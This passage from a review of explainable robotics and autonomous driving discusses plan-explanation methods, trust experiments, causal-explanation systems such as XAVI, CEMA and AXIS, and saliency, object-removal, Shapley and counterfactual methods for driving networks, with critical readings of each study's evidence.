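One example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm automatically lowers the torso. To carry a block across a room, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the arm expects it to pick up the block, move, and put it down. If every action counts equally, the robot's four-action plan looks worse than the person's three-action plan, so tucking looks like a waste of time. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the person knows this, they can see that no three-action plan will work.

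The explanation leaves out the torso because the plan makes sense without it. But if the person later learns that the torso must be low before the robot moves, and not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan they had accepted looks as if it will fail. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define *monotonic* explanations, which no later correction can undo. In this case, the robot would have to mention from the start that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

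The group then tested the idea on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). The study used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had made the human commander's map out of date. In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Those not asked to be brief mostly gave every difference between the maps, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Many participants in the first group also added written comments, and people were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

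In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best one. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, although this doesn't show how they would have done without one. Some routes were already the best on the participants' own map and so should have needed no explanation, but participants still asked for one about a third of the time. Such routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's preferred routes, which needed an average of two or three corrections to explain.

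The method's main weakness is that the robot has to know what the person believes. In these studies, the researchers supplied the person's map. In a kitchen, the robot would have to guess whether someone had noticed the dishwasher door. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out this assumption and lets the user ask, for example, "why didn't you go to the table first?" The planner adds the alternative as a constraint and works out what would follow. The question gives the robot some evidence of what the person expected, but the robot has to wait for the person to ask.

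Even if the robot knows exactly what the person believes, it may have to choose between several minimal explanations. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users can value these explanations differently, even though they are equivalent in theory.

### The medicine-bottle experiment

Robots that learn some of their skills from data are harder to explain in this way. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps, then compared ways of showing people what it was doing. The robot learned from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a glove that measured the forces on the hand.

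The robot used two components to choose its actions. A symbolic planner had learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, such as grasp, push, twist and pull. A haptic model, made of neural networks, predicted the next action from the forces on the robot's gripper. Together they opened more bottles than either did alone. On the bottle with the most complicated lock, which the robot had to pinch in the right places, the haptic model did better than the symbolic planner.

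The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups and showed them videos of the robot succeeding once and failing once with the same bottle. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw the planner's choice of actions as it happened, a display of the forces on the gripper, or both. At the end of each video, the last group read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly predicted the next action from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

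| Explanation | Average trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Haptic display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Symbolic display | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Symbolic and haptic displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The averages come from Edmonds and colleagues' supplementary material. People who saw the symbolic display, with or without the haptic one, trusted the robot more than those who saw no explanation or only the text. They also made better predictions than people who saw no explanation. The text improved predictions but not trust. The haptic display alone had no reliable effect on either.

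The evidence is stronger for prediction than for trust. The five groups can be paired in ten ways, and a strict correction for that many comparisons would require p-values below 0.005. The improvements in prediction from the symbolic display (p = 0.004) and from both displays (p = 0.002) would pass, but the differences in trust, with p-values between 0.019 and 0.030, would not. The symbolic display also showed people the names of the actions they would later choose between, which may have given them an advantage. And because the text was less detailed than the displays and came later, the experiment doesn't show whether words would have worked better if they had appeared as the robot acted.

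The higher trust may not have been deserved. All five groups judged the same robot, just after watching it fail one of two attempts. If the robot in the videos used both components, as it did when it performed best, the symbolic display showed only part of how it chose its actions. Yet people who saw only that display trusted the robot almost as much as people who saw both. For the bottle with the pinch lock, the missing part probably mattered more.

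### What lies beneath the symbols

Even the haptic display showed only the forces that went into the neural networks, in red where the gripper pressed hard and green where it didn't press at all. It didn't show why a pattern of force led to a push rather than a twist. The symbolic display also didn't explain how the robot carried out a "push", which was the name of a movement that the researchers had designed by hand.

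Perception has the same problem. Mota and Sridharan's robot misjudged the spatial relations between objects about 15% of the time. When its vision software assigned an observation a high probability, the robot stored it as certain. So the robot says "I observed the green can on the white block" whether the probability was close to 1 or barely high enough to be stored. The explanation goes no further back than that observation, so if the software mistook something else for a can, an engineer can't learn from the explanation what it was.

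A robot with explicit beliefs and goals can therefore explain its choices only in terms of the symbols it uses to represent them. This is enough in the dishwasher example, where the user mainly needs to know about the door. It is less helpful when the fault lies in a learned component, such as a vision system that often mistakes open doors for closed ones.

### Letting a language model do the talking

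Explanations taken directly from plans and rules can be long and stilted, so some recent systems pass them to a language model for rewording. The danger is that the model adds something that isn't in the robot's records. (Models that write a robot's reasoning can do this too: in *R³* (2026), one sometimes invented objects before further training.)

One precaution is to keep the language model from making decisions. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) argue in *ChatBDI* that language models are excellent at producing sentences but are not reasoners or planners. In their system, a BDI program does the reasoning, and the language model translates between the program's messages and ordinary language.

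This separation protects the robot's actions but not necessarily its explanations. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) discusses an earlier system that gives a language model a BDI program's "mind state" and asks the model to explain the behaviour. The paper warns that such an explanation isn't guaranteed to match the reasoning that produced the action. Its own method builds the explanation from the behaviour tree, the branching structure of checks and actions that controls the robot, so it doesn't depend on a language model to work out the reason.

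In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) use logical rules to select the facts for an explanation and a language model to word it. Their robot inspects computer drive cases with a person. For each run, the robot records the time taken, the number of tasks and the amount of human help it needed. It classes the run as typical only if all three figures fall within their most common ranges. To compare two runs, a program retrieves the relevant facts from the robot's memory, and the language model turns them into a short explanation.

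The explanations were shorter and easier to read than the originals, and scored well for similarity of meaning. But similarity is a weak test for invented content, because a long explanation can stay close to the original overall and still get one fact wrong, such as which of the two runs needed more help. A stricter test would check every claim in the explanation against the facts that the program retrieved.

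## How can a planner work out which factor caused a manoeuvre?

A robot that works from a library of plans can look up the conditions that made it adopt a particular plan. A car whose planner compares alternatives is harder to explain, because the planner stores the surrounding vehicles and a score for each option, but not which vehicle made the winning option better than the rest. One way to identify that vehicle is to replay the decision with something changed. If the car would have stayed in its lane had the vehicle ahead kept its speed, the slowing vehicle was a factor in the lane change.

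Researchers at the University of Edinburgh have built three systems that work out which factor caused a simulated car's manoeuvre, and they use the same example for all three. A self-driving car is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road, heading straight on, when another car (vehicle 1) cuts in from the left lane and slows down. The self-driving car then moves into the left lane.

The car's planner is called IGP2, and Albrecht and colleagues published it in 2021. It starts by inferring what the other drivers want, on the assumption that they drive rationally. Cutting in and then slowing makes sense if vehicle 1 is about to turn right at the junction ahead, so the planner gives that goal a high probability. It then searches for the best manoeuvres:

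1. It draws a goal and a trajectory for each of the other vehicles, according to their probabilities.
2. It simulates a sequence of manoeuvres for its own car, such as changing left and then continuing, while the others follow those trajectories.
3. It scores the result on several components, including the time taken, the smoothness of the ride and whether there was a collision.
4. It repeats this many times, using the earlier scores to decide what to try next, and finally drives the best sequence it found.

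### From the search to a sentence

*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) presents XAVI, a system that explains a decision from the record of this search. XAVI turns the record into a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The variables are the other vehicles' goals and trajectories, the car's manoeuvres, the components of the score, and the outcome. XAVI gets many of the probabilities by counting. For example, if the search reached a situation 50 times and continued straight on in 10 of them, the probability of continuing straight on in that situation is 0.2.

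Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes instead of going straight. XAVI works out the most likely outcome of going straight, then compares the expected score R for the two options, component by component:

ΔR = E[R | actual manoeuvres] − E[R | alternative manoeuvres]

XAVI's explanation includes the components with the largest differences as effects. To choose a cause, XAVI calculates how much the probabilities of the car's own manoeuvres would shift if a particular vehicle followed a particular trajectory. It then uses a fixed grammar to turn the results into a sentence. In this case, the explanation is that the trip would probably have taken longer if the car had gone straight, because vehicle 1 is likely to move into the right-hand lane and then turn off.

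The researchers ran two scenarios ten times each, with random starting positions and speeds, and compared XAVI's sentences with the explanations in the IGP2 paper. They concluded that XAVI captured some of the causes. When the two cars started close together, XAVI's explanation also included the fact that going straight would probably have led to a collision, which the IGP2 paper's explanation did not mention. No passengers or other members of the public judged the sentences.

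XAVI works out the effect and the cause separately, then joins them with "because", which can produce a false explanation. In the second scenario, the car turns right at a junction while vehicle 1 waits to turn left. If a user asks about turning left instead, XAVI can generate the explanation that the car would not have reached its goal because vehicle 1 likely turns left. But the goal was to the right, so the car would not have reached it by turning left, whatever vehicle 1 did. The researchers acknowledge that vehicle 1 is not directly responsible for this outcome.

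The measure of influence also fails if the planner predicts only one trajectory for a vehicle, because the vehicle then scores zero whether or not it affected the car. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest running the planner again with each vehicle removed, but note that this could take a lot of computing. They also found XAVI's causes too coarse. It gave "changes right then exits right" as the cause of both the slower trip and the collision, although the slowing explains the delay and the cutting in explains the collision.

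### Sampling alternative futures

The group's next system, CEMA, describes the other vehicles in more detail and does not need a fixed network of causes. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, based it on a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas. According to this theory, people imagine different ways that an event could have gone, and pick as its cause whatever goes together most closely with the outcome across those possibilities. CEMA does something similar with simulations:

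1. It rewinds the record of the drive to a moment before the action.
2. It simulates many possible futures from that moment. The researchers used 100.
3. For each future, it notes whether the car took the action and records each component of the score.
4. It describes what every vehicle did as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it slowed down, stopped, changed lanes or drove more slowly than the car.
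5. It ranks the possible causes by how strongly they vary with the action.

CEMA ranks purposes (teleological causes) separately from what other vehicles did beforehand (mechanistic causes). To rank purposes, it averages each score component over the futures with the action and subtracts the average over the futures without it. If the largest difference is in travel time, the explanation is that the car changed lanes to save time. To rank mechanistic causes, it fits a logistic regression, a formula that predicts from the features whether the car took the action. Each feature's score is its weight in the formula.

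CEMA rewinds to just before the lane change to rank purposes, but one manoeuvre further to rank mechanistic causes, so that in some futures vehicle 1 never cuts in. It then scores mechanistic causes separately for the time before the lane change and the time after it began. Otherwise, a feature's effects could cancel out if it made the lane change more likely at one moment and less likely at another.

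The researchers coded the questions by hand, and simple sentence-writing software produced the answers. When a passenger asks why the car will change lanes, it says this will shorten the trip. If the passenger then asks why, it answers that vehicle 1 will be slower, and then that vehicle 1 will decelerate and turn right. It also says it would have gone straight on if vehicle 1 had not cut in. The passenger hears the purpose first and can then ask for the causes. People tend to rate purposes highly in explanations of driving.

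### An example with invented numbers

Suppose CEMA samples 100 futures for the lane change, with these invented results:

| | Car changes lanes | Car stays in its lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Vehicle ahead keeps its speed | 6 | 34 | 40 |

The car changes lanes in 90% of the futures where the vehicle ahead slows, but in only 15% of the others. The difference is 75 percentage points, and the correlation between the slowing and the lane change is 0.75. In a plain logistic regression with this one feature, its weight would be the logarithm of the odds ratio:

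ln((54 × 34) / (6 × 6)) = ln 51 ≈ 3.9

Now suppose an oncoming car speeds up in 50 of the futures. The self-driving car changes lanes in 30 of those and in 30 of the other 50, so the oncoming car's weight is zero. CEMA would name the slowing vehicle and leave out the oncoming one. In practice, CEMA fits all the features together, so the slowing vehicle's weight would be lower if another feature carried much of the same information.

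To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA samples a new set of possible futures starting just before it. Say the car changes lanes in 80 of these futures and takes 14 seconds on average to reach its goal. In the other 20, it stays behind vehicle 1 and takes 19 seconds. There are no collisions in either group. The lane change saves five seconds and makes no difference to collisions, so CEMA would give saving time, but not safety, as its purpose.

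### Tests in simulation and with people

The researchers tested CEMA on the lane change and three other scenarios. In the other three, the car joins a road or roundabout without stopping, because another vehicle's behaviour suggests that it is safe. For example, a driver on the main road stops short of a queue, which makes sense only if she is leaving a gap for the car. The causes CEMA identified agreed with the explanations in the IGP2 paper, but this was not an independent check, because two of the researchers had also worked on IGP2.

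CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers added irrelevant traffic, even in the largest version of the lane-change scenario, which had 20 vehicles and 180 features. The scores also changed little when they varied the number of sampled futures from 5 to 100, or made the planner's predictions less and less certain until every goal was almost equally likely.

They then compared CEMA's explanations with ones written by members of the public, using five from CEMA and 25 good human ones for each scenario. They asked 200 people in the US to rate a random ten for each of two scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold and were told that the car had generated them. With this label, CEMA's explanations averaged 3.31 and the human ones 3.15 among raters with no experience of automated driving. Without it, the averages were 3.09 and 3.10. (According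 to the paper's text, CEMA was also ahead without the label, but these averages follow from the coefficients in its appendix.) So CEMA did about as well as people when its explanations were unlabelled, and its small lead in the other group may have come from the label.

The evidence on trust is weaker. People who had already rated the explanations scored 0.11 points higher on questions about trust in self-driving cars than people who had not. But they had read both kinds of explanation, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA. Raters who liked CEMA's explanations more also trusted self-driving cars more, though people who already trust these cars may rate their explanations more highly. Trust was low in both groups. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may prefer more cautious driving. If so, an explanation has to justify a choice the passenger dislikes.

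### Letting a language model question the simulator

For comparison, the researchers described the four scenarios to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and asked it to explain the car's actions. It found the right causes in two scenarios but not the other two. For one junction, it answered that the car should have given way. It had only the descriptions and could not check what would have happened in other circumstances.

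*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's third system, AXIS, in which a language model tests possible causes in a simulator. The model receives a record of the drive, the passenger's question and four commands. It can remove a vehicle, add one, change what a vehicle does from a chosen moment onwards, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. After each command, the simulator returns the resulting movements and scores as text, and the model writes a provisional explanation. It can do this up to ten times before writing the final one. In the lane-change example, the model removes vehicle 1 and finds that the car stays in its lane. It then makes the car stay behind vehicle 1 and finds that the trip is slower and less safe.

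CEMA looks for patterns across many random futures. Removing vehicle 1 is an intervention because it changes one thing, so it shows directly whether the car still changes lanes. However, a language model now chooses the tests and interprets the results.

The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on 22 questions across ten scenarios, some with hidden vehicles and some where another driver behaved irrationally. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated how correct the answers were against an expert's explanation, and how satisfying, complete, detailed and trustworthy they seemed (the "preference" score). It also used each explanation to choose the car's goal and next action from four options. In the table, the first figure is for the language model alone and the second for the same model with AXIS.

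| Model | Correctness, out of 5 | Preference, out of 5 | Goals predicted | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

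Correctness rose for all five models, and goal prediction rose for four. There were only 22 questions, so each of the four gains in goal prediction represents just three to five more right answers. Action prediction and preference each fell for three models. Without any explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions, so DeepSeek-R1's explanations with AXIS did not help it predict either.

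The comparison also gives AXIS an advantage. A model working alone had one attempt at each answer. With AXIS, most models went through about five rounds, and the researchers used the explanation the judge scored highest on correctness and preference combined. Picking the best of five attempts would tend to raise the scores even if the simulations were useless. The researchers also plotted the scores for each round, and report that even intermediate explanations could beat the models working alone.

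No people took part, and their scores might differ from the judge's. It often gave lower scores to explanations that left out exact times and distances, but Gyevnár and colleagues think people might find those details superfluous. They plan a study with human participants. The models could also rely too heavily on the latest result. Llama sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests, then based its whole explanation on the result.

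### What replaying a decision requires

All of these methods need a simulator and some way to re-run the drivers in it. Gyevnar and colleagues say that suitable models are widely available for driving, and that CEMA can use a planner, a trained driving policy or a model learned from recorded traffic. But in the AXIS paper, they concede that the probabilistic model CEMA needs is not always easy to get. AXIS needs only a simulator in which someone can override a vehicle's actions. In the conference version, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add that such a simulator could be learned from data or built from existing planning methods.

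But if the simulated driver differs from the real one, the explanation is accurate only for the simulated driver. For example, the real car might slow beside every parked van, while the simulated car slows only for pedestrians. The replay would then suggest that a pedestrian made the difference, even though the real car would have slowed anyway. These simulators also work with the positions and speeds of vehicles, so they can't reproduce a mistake in detecting them. To test a network that drives from camera images, someone would have to change the images themselves.

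The answer also depends on which alternatives the program samples. The conference version of the AXIS paper gives the example of a drunk driver who hits a tree. People tend to blame the alcohol, because in similar situations the car crashes when the driver is drunk and doesn't when he is sober. Without the tree, a drunk driver would probably still have crashed into something. If all the imagined alternatives took place on a plain that was empty except for one tree, the tree would matter much more.

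CEMA's scores stayed stable when the researchers made the planner's predictions less certain. That test changes how likely each prediction is, but it can't add something the planner never predicted. CEMA also can't score a factor that is the same in every predicted future. If a parked van hides half of a crosswalk, it will probably stay parked in all 100 futures, so CEMA will have nothing to compare. AXIS could remove the van if its language model suggested it.

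CEMA can also report an effect as a cause. One of its features is whether another vehicle is slower than the car. If the car stays behind vehicle 1, it has to slow to the same speed, but if it changes lanes, it can keep its speed and vehicle 1 will be slower. So "vehicle 1 is slower than us" may correlate with the lane change partly because the lane change made it true. CEMA follows a theory of how people choose causes, and people can make this mistake too.

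The calculation for purposes has a similar problem. It borrows a formula from randomised trials, but the planner doesn't change lanes at random. In the invented table, suppose that the trip takes 20 seconds if the car stays behind a slowing vehicle, 14 if it changes lanes to pass one, and 13 whenever the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. Changing lanes saves six seconds when the vehicle ahead slows, but the average trip is 13.9 seconds with a lane change and about 14.1 without, because most trips without a lane change are ones where the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. Starting from just before the lane change should reduce this problem, since vehicle 1 is already slowing by then.

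### When two factors are each enough

Suppose a car is waiting to turn onto a main road, with one vehicle coming from the left and another from the right. Either would be enough to make it wait. If we remove only one, the car still waits for the other, so neither would count as a cause in a test that removes one vehicle at a time.

Sampling can help if the planner's predictions for the two vehicles are uncertain. Suppose each vehicle independently keeps coming in half of the sampled futures and turns off in the rest. The car then waits in all the futures where the left-hand vehicle keeps coming, and in half of those where it turns off. The same is true of the right-hand vehicle, so both get the same, fairly high score.

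The scores become misleading if one vehicle is more predictable. Suppose the left-hand vehicle keeps coming in 90 of 100 futures and the right-hand one in 50. The left-hand vehicle raises the chance of waiting from 50% to 100%, while the right-hand one raises it only from 90% to 100%. CEMA would rank the left-hand vehicle far higher, even though both were actually coming and either alone would have been enough to make the car wait.

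If the planner is certain that both vehicles will keep coming, the method can fail completely, because the car waits in every sampled future and CEMA has nothing to compare the waiting with. CEMA guards against such certainty by giving every goal at least a small probability. With the paper's setting and two possible goals per vehicle, each vehicle would turn off in about 8% of the futures, and both would turn off in about 0.7%. Around half of all samples of 100 futures would therefore still contain none in which the car doesn't wait. The paper doesn't discuss this case.

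AXIS doesn't solve the problem either, at least with the commands described in its paper. Each command changes one vehicle, and each simulation starts again from the recorded drive, so the language model can't remove both vehicles at once. It might still guess that both mattered, because the record shows both approaching. Letting it remove vehicles in pairs would help, but a scene with 20 other vehicles has 190 pairs, and each pair would need a separate simulation.

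## How can factors be found inside a network that drives from camera images?

AXIS can delete a vehicle from a simulated scene because the simulator stores each vehicle separately, but an end-to-end model has no separate entry for each vehicle. Training adjusts the model's millions of weights to make its output more accurate, without requiring it to keep a list of objects. Kuznietsov and colleagues call its internal representations sub-symbolic, in contrast to the explicit symbols of older AI programs.

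Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, looked for object names inside Alpamayo 1, the NVIDIA model described in the Alpamayo-R1 paper. They used a logit lens, which translates a model's internal values into the words they most resemble. If the model represented a bus in a form the lens could translate, painting the bus out of the picture should make the word "bus" less likely. The probabilities changed by only about 0.00001, and "bus" became slightly more likely. The model may still represent buses in a form the lens can't translate, because removing one changes the planned trajectory. Most methods for finding factors therefore start from the picture and measure how each part of it affects the output.

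### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image according to how much they seem to matter to the network. One way to calculate it uses gradients. If y is the network's score for braking and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows

|∂y/∂xᵢ|

A pixel's gradient is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method, works on a late layer of the network, which consists of many coarse grids that respond to different learned patterns. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the image.

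An attention map shows how much weight the network gives each region of the image. The network calculates these weights as it drives. Each region i gets a weight αᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the network passes on the sum Σ αᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ stands for the region's features. Some systems also use the weights to guide a second network that writes explanations.

Neither a gradient map nor an attention map shows that a pedestrian caused the braking. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the image, and a large change may have a quite different effect. Suppose the braking score equals the evidence for a pedestrian, capped at 1, and a woman in plain view gives evidence of 3. Making her slightly fainter leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero and the map doesn't highlight her. Yet removing her would lower the score to 0. An attention map can highlight a region that doesn't affect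 the braking, because later layers may not use the region's features even when its attention weight is large.

Heat maps also show which part of an image mattered, but not what about it mattered. In *OCTET*, Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a traffic light, where a bright patch over the light doesn't show whether its colour made any difference.

Some heat maps hardly depend on the network. Zemni and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. One of its checks replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network learned, and then draws the map again. If the map explains the network, it should change a great deal. With some methods it barely changed, because the map mostly traced edges in the image, which don't depend on the weights. Such a map would outline the van, the woman and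 the kerb even for a network that had never learned to drive.

A method that passes the check could still be unfaithful in other ways. At best, a heat map shows a passenger that the output was sensitive to the area around the van, which doesn't justify adding "because a pedestrian was stepping out".

### Networks that select objects

Designers can build a network that picks out a few whole objects and uses them to decide, instead of colouring pixels. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) built one in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* and created a dataset for it, BDD-OIA, with 22,924 short clips of busy streets. Paid annotators marked which of four actions were possible (moving forward, stopping or slowing, going left, going right) and chose from 21 explanations, such as "Traffic light is green".

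The network first detects objects in the image. A selector then scores them and passes on the top ten, along with features of the whole scene. The network uses these objects and features to predict the possible actions and the explanations.

Learning to explain made the network better at choosing actions. Its F1 score for actions, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, rose from 0.675 to 0.734. Xu and colleagues suggest that it's easier to learn when to stop if the training data also includes the reason, such as a red light. But this doesn't make the explanations faithful, because the network produces them alongside its actions and doesn't use them to choose what to do. It also learned its explanations from people who had seen the street but not the network's inner workings.

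The selected objects turn out to matter less than the design suggests:

| Information used | Actions (F1) | Explanations (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene and ten selected objects | 0.734 | 0.422 |
| Whole scene and ten random objects | 0.709 | 0.413 |
| Whole scene only | 0.704 | 0.419 |

A pedestrian outside the top ten can still influence the action through the features of the whole scene. For comparison, Xu and colleagues adapted an earlier network that uses selected objects without those features, and it scored 0.711 for actions. The objects it selects are a more reliable list of candidate factors because other objects have far less opportunity to affect the decision, but a selected object might still have no effect.

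The BDD-OIA network gives a passenger a prediction of the explanation an onlooker would choose. The prediction is often poor, with an F1 score of 0.42, which falls to 0.21 when rare explanations count as much as common ones.

### Removing one object at a time

A more direct test is to remove an object from the image and run the network again. Because this is an intervention, it can show that the object made a difference. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Li and colleagues that uses it to find the objects responsible for a driving decision. If the network's output changes from "Stop" to "Go" when an object disappears, that object was a factor in the stop. The size of the effect can be written as

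effect of object i = P(stop | full scene) − P(stop | scene without i)

This would expose the false caption in the crosswalk example. If the woman were erased, a car that had slowed for her would drive on, but a car that had slowed for the van would still slow. Erasing the van is harder, because the editing program has to generate whatever the van was hiding. If it fills in more of the woman, the edit removes the van and also makes her more visible.

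Panda and colleagues tried removal on a large scale with Alpamayo 1. They took 210 front-camera images from streets in Boston and Singapore, choosing moments with many objects in view. An image-editing model erased each object in turn and filled the gap with plausible background, which produced 3,062 edited images. For each image, Alpamayo 1 generated several trajectories, and the researchers averaged them. They then measured how far the average trajectory had moved:

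AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

Here p̄ₜ is the car's average planned position at time t, and T is the number of positions in the trajectory.

| Object removed | Number | Average shift (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 |

Reassuringly, traffic lights have a large effect for their size, and removing a red light shifted the trajectory by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. A program could identify the colour of only 119 of the lights, however. Other results are odd. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed had more influence than one who was stepping into the car's path.

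The rankings were also unstable. The researchers ran the experiment three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the model's random choices. Only 40% of objects in the top three stayed there, and fewer than 6% of all objects kept their exact rank. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. That may be right, but random variation in the trajectories would also reshuffle the rankings. They also found that 49% of removals brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's, which they interpret as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole. We would expect roughly the same result if removals pushed the trajectory in random directions.

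Larger objects tended to produce larger shifts. This could be because they matter more on the road, or because erasing them changes more of the image. Repainting an equally large patch of empty background would help distinguish these explanations. The model also received only a single still image, with its other cameras blanked out, so it might respond differently in normal driving.

If erasing a red light makes the car drive on in run after run, it is reasonable to tell a passenger that the car stopped for the light. But an unstable ranking of a dozen objects doesn't justify telling the passenger which one mattered most. Researchers can also remove objects to check a model's written reasons, as in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026).

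### Sharing the credit

Removing one object at a time has the same weakness here as with a planner. If a pedestrian and a red light are each enough to stop the car, it still stops when only one of them is removed. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by considering every combination of objects.

Let N be the set of n objects in the scene, and let v(S) be the network's braking score when only the objects in S remain. The Shapley value of object i is

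φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. In other words, start with an empty street and add the objects one at a time. Note how much the braking score rises when object i arrives, and average this over every possible order.

Here is a case with two objects and invented scores, in which the car brakes if the score is above 0.5:

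| Objects in the image | Braking score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.70 |
| Red light only | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.95 |

The car brakes for either object alone, so removing just one would not change its action. An object's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score across the two orders in which the objects can be added to the empty street. The pedestrian raises the score by 0.65 if added first and by 0.05 if added second, an average of 0.35. The light raises it by 0.85 if added first and by 0.25 if added second, an average of 0.55. The two values add up to 0.90, the difference in score between the empty street and the full scene.

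A passenger could learn from this that both objects contributed and that the light contributed more. But Shapley values don't show what would have happened without one of them. Suppose the braking score is 0.9 when a pedestrian, a red light or both are present, and 0 when the street is empty. Each object's Shapley value is 0.45. Now suppose a car brakes behind a cyclist because an oncoming bus prevents it from passing. If the score is 0.9 with both present and 0 otherwise, the cyclist and the bus also get 0.45 each. Yet the first car would still have braked without the pedestrian, while the second would not have braked without the cyclist.

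The calculation also becomes slow with many objects. Twenty objects have over a million combinations, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample. Each combination needs its own image, with the other objects removed. According to Panda and colleagues, PixelSHAP, a 2025 method for traffic scenes, blacks out the objects it removes. A network that wasn't trained on images with black, pedestrian-shaped holes may react to the hole itself instead of the pedestrian's absence. Filling the hole with a realistic background avoids this problem, but if the street is busy, much of the picture has to be invented.

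### The smallest change that flips the decision

Removing a traffic light from an image can show that the light affected the network's decision, but not whether its colour did. Counterfactual image methods look for the smallest realistic change that would flip the decision, and that change could be to a single property of an object, such as its colour.

STEEX (2022) changes the appearance of things in a driving scene but keeps the layout fixed, so it can't show whether the distance to the car ahead mattered. OCTET can also move, add and remove objects. It represents the image as 40 "blobs", each with a position and a style, and adjusts them until the decision changes, with a penalty for straying from the original.

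Zemni and colleagues tested whether OCTET's images help people understand a network. They trained a network to judge from an image whether a car could turn right, with a deliberate flaw that let cars on the left also affect its answer. Twenty people saw examples of its decisions with counterfactual images, and twenty saw the same decisions without them. When shown new images, the first group correctly predicted the network's answer 70% of the time and the second group 52.5%. Thirteen people in the first group mentioned the left side when describing what they had learned, and nobody in the second group did. The study was small and used a network that judges still images, but it tested people's understanding instead of asking how satisfied they were.

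### Editing a written scene

*DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that plan from a written description instead of camera images. The description gives the car's type, speed, acceleration and recent positions, then the position, type, speed and distance of each nearby vehicle. The planner, called LC-LLM, writes a digit that stands for keeping the lane, moving left or moving right, then a trajectory for the next four seconds. The possible factors are already in words, but it still isn't clear which determined the decision.

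To find a small edit that flips it, DRIV-EX works as follows:

1. It takes a target decision, such as moving right.
2. It converts the description into the lists of numbers that the planner uses to represent words and digits. It then calculates how to adjust these numbers to make the target more likely.
3. The adjusted numbers may not correspond to sensible text, so a second language model, trained on scene descriptions, rewrites the scene with the adjusted numbers as a guide. At each position, it picks the piece of text with the highest value of l + B + B′. Here l measures how well the text fits a normal description, B penalises distance from the adjusted numbers, and B′ penalises distance from the original text.
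4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, 15 times in the main experiment. Among the versions that flip the decision, it keeps the one closest to the original.

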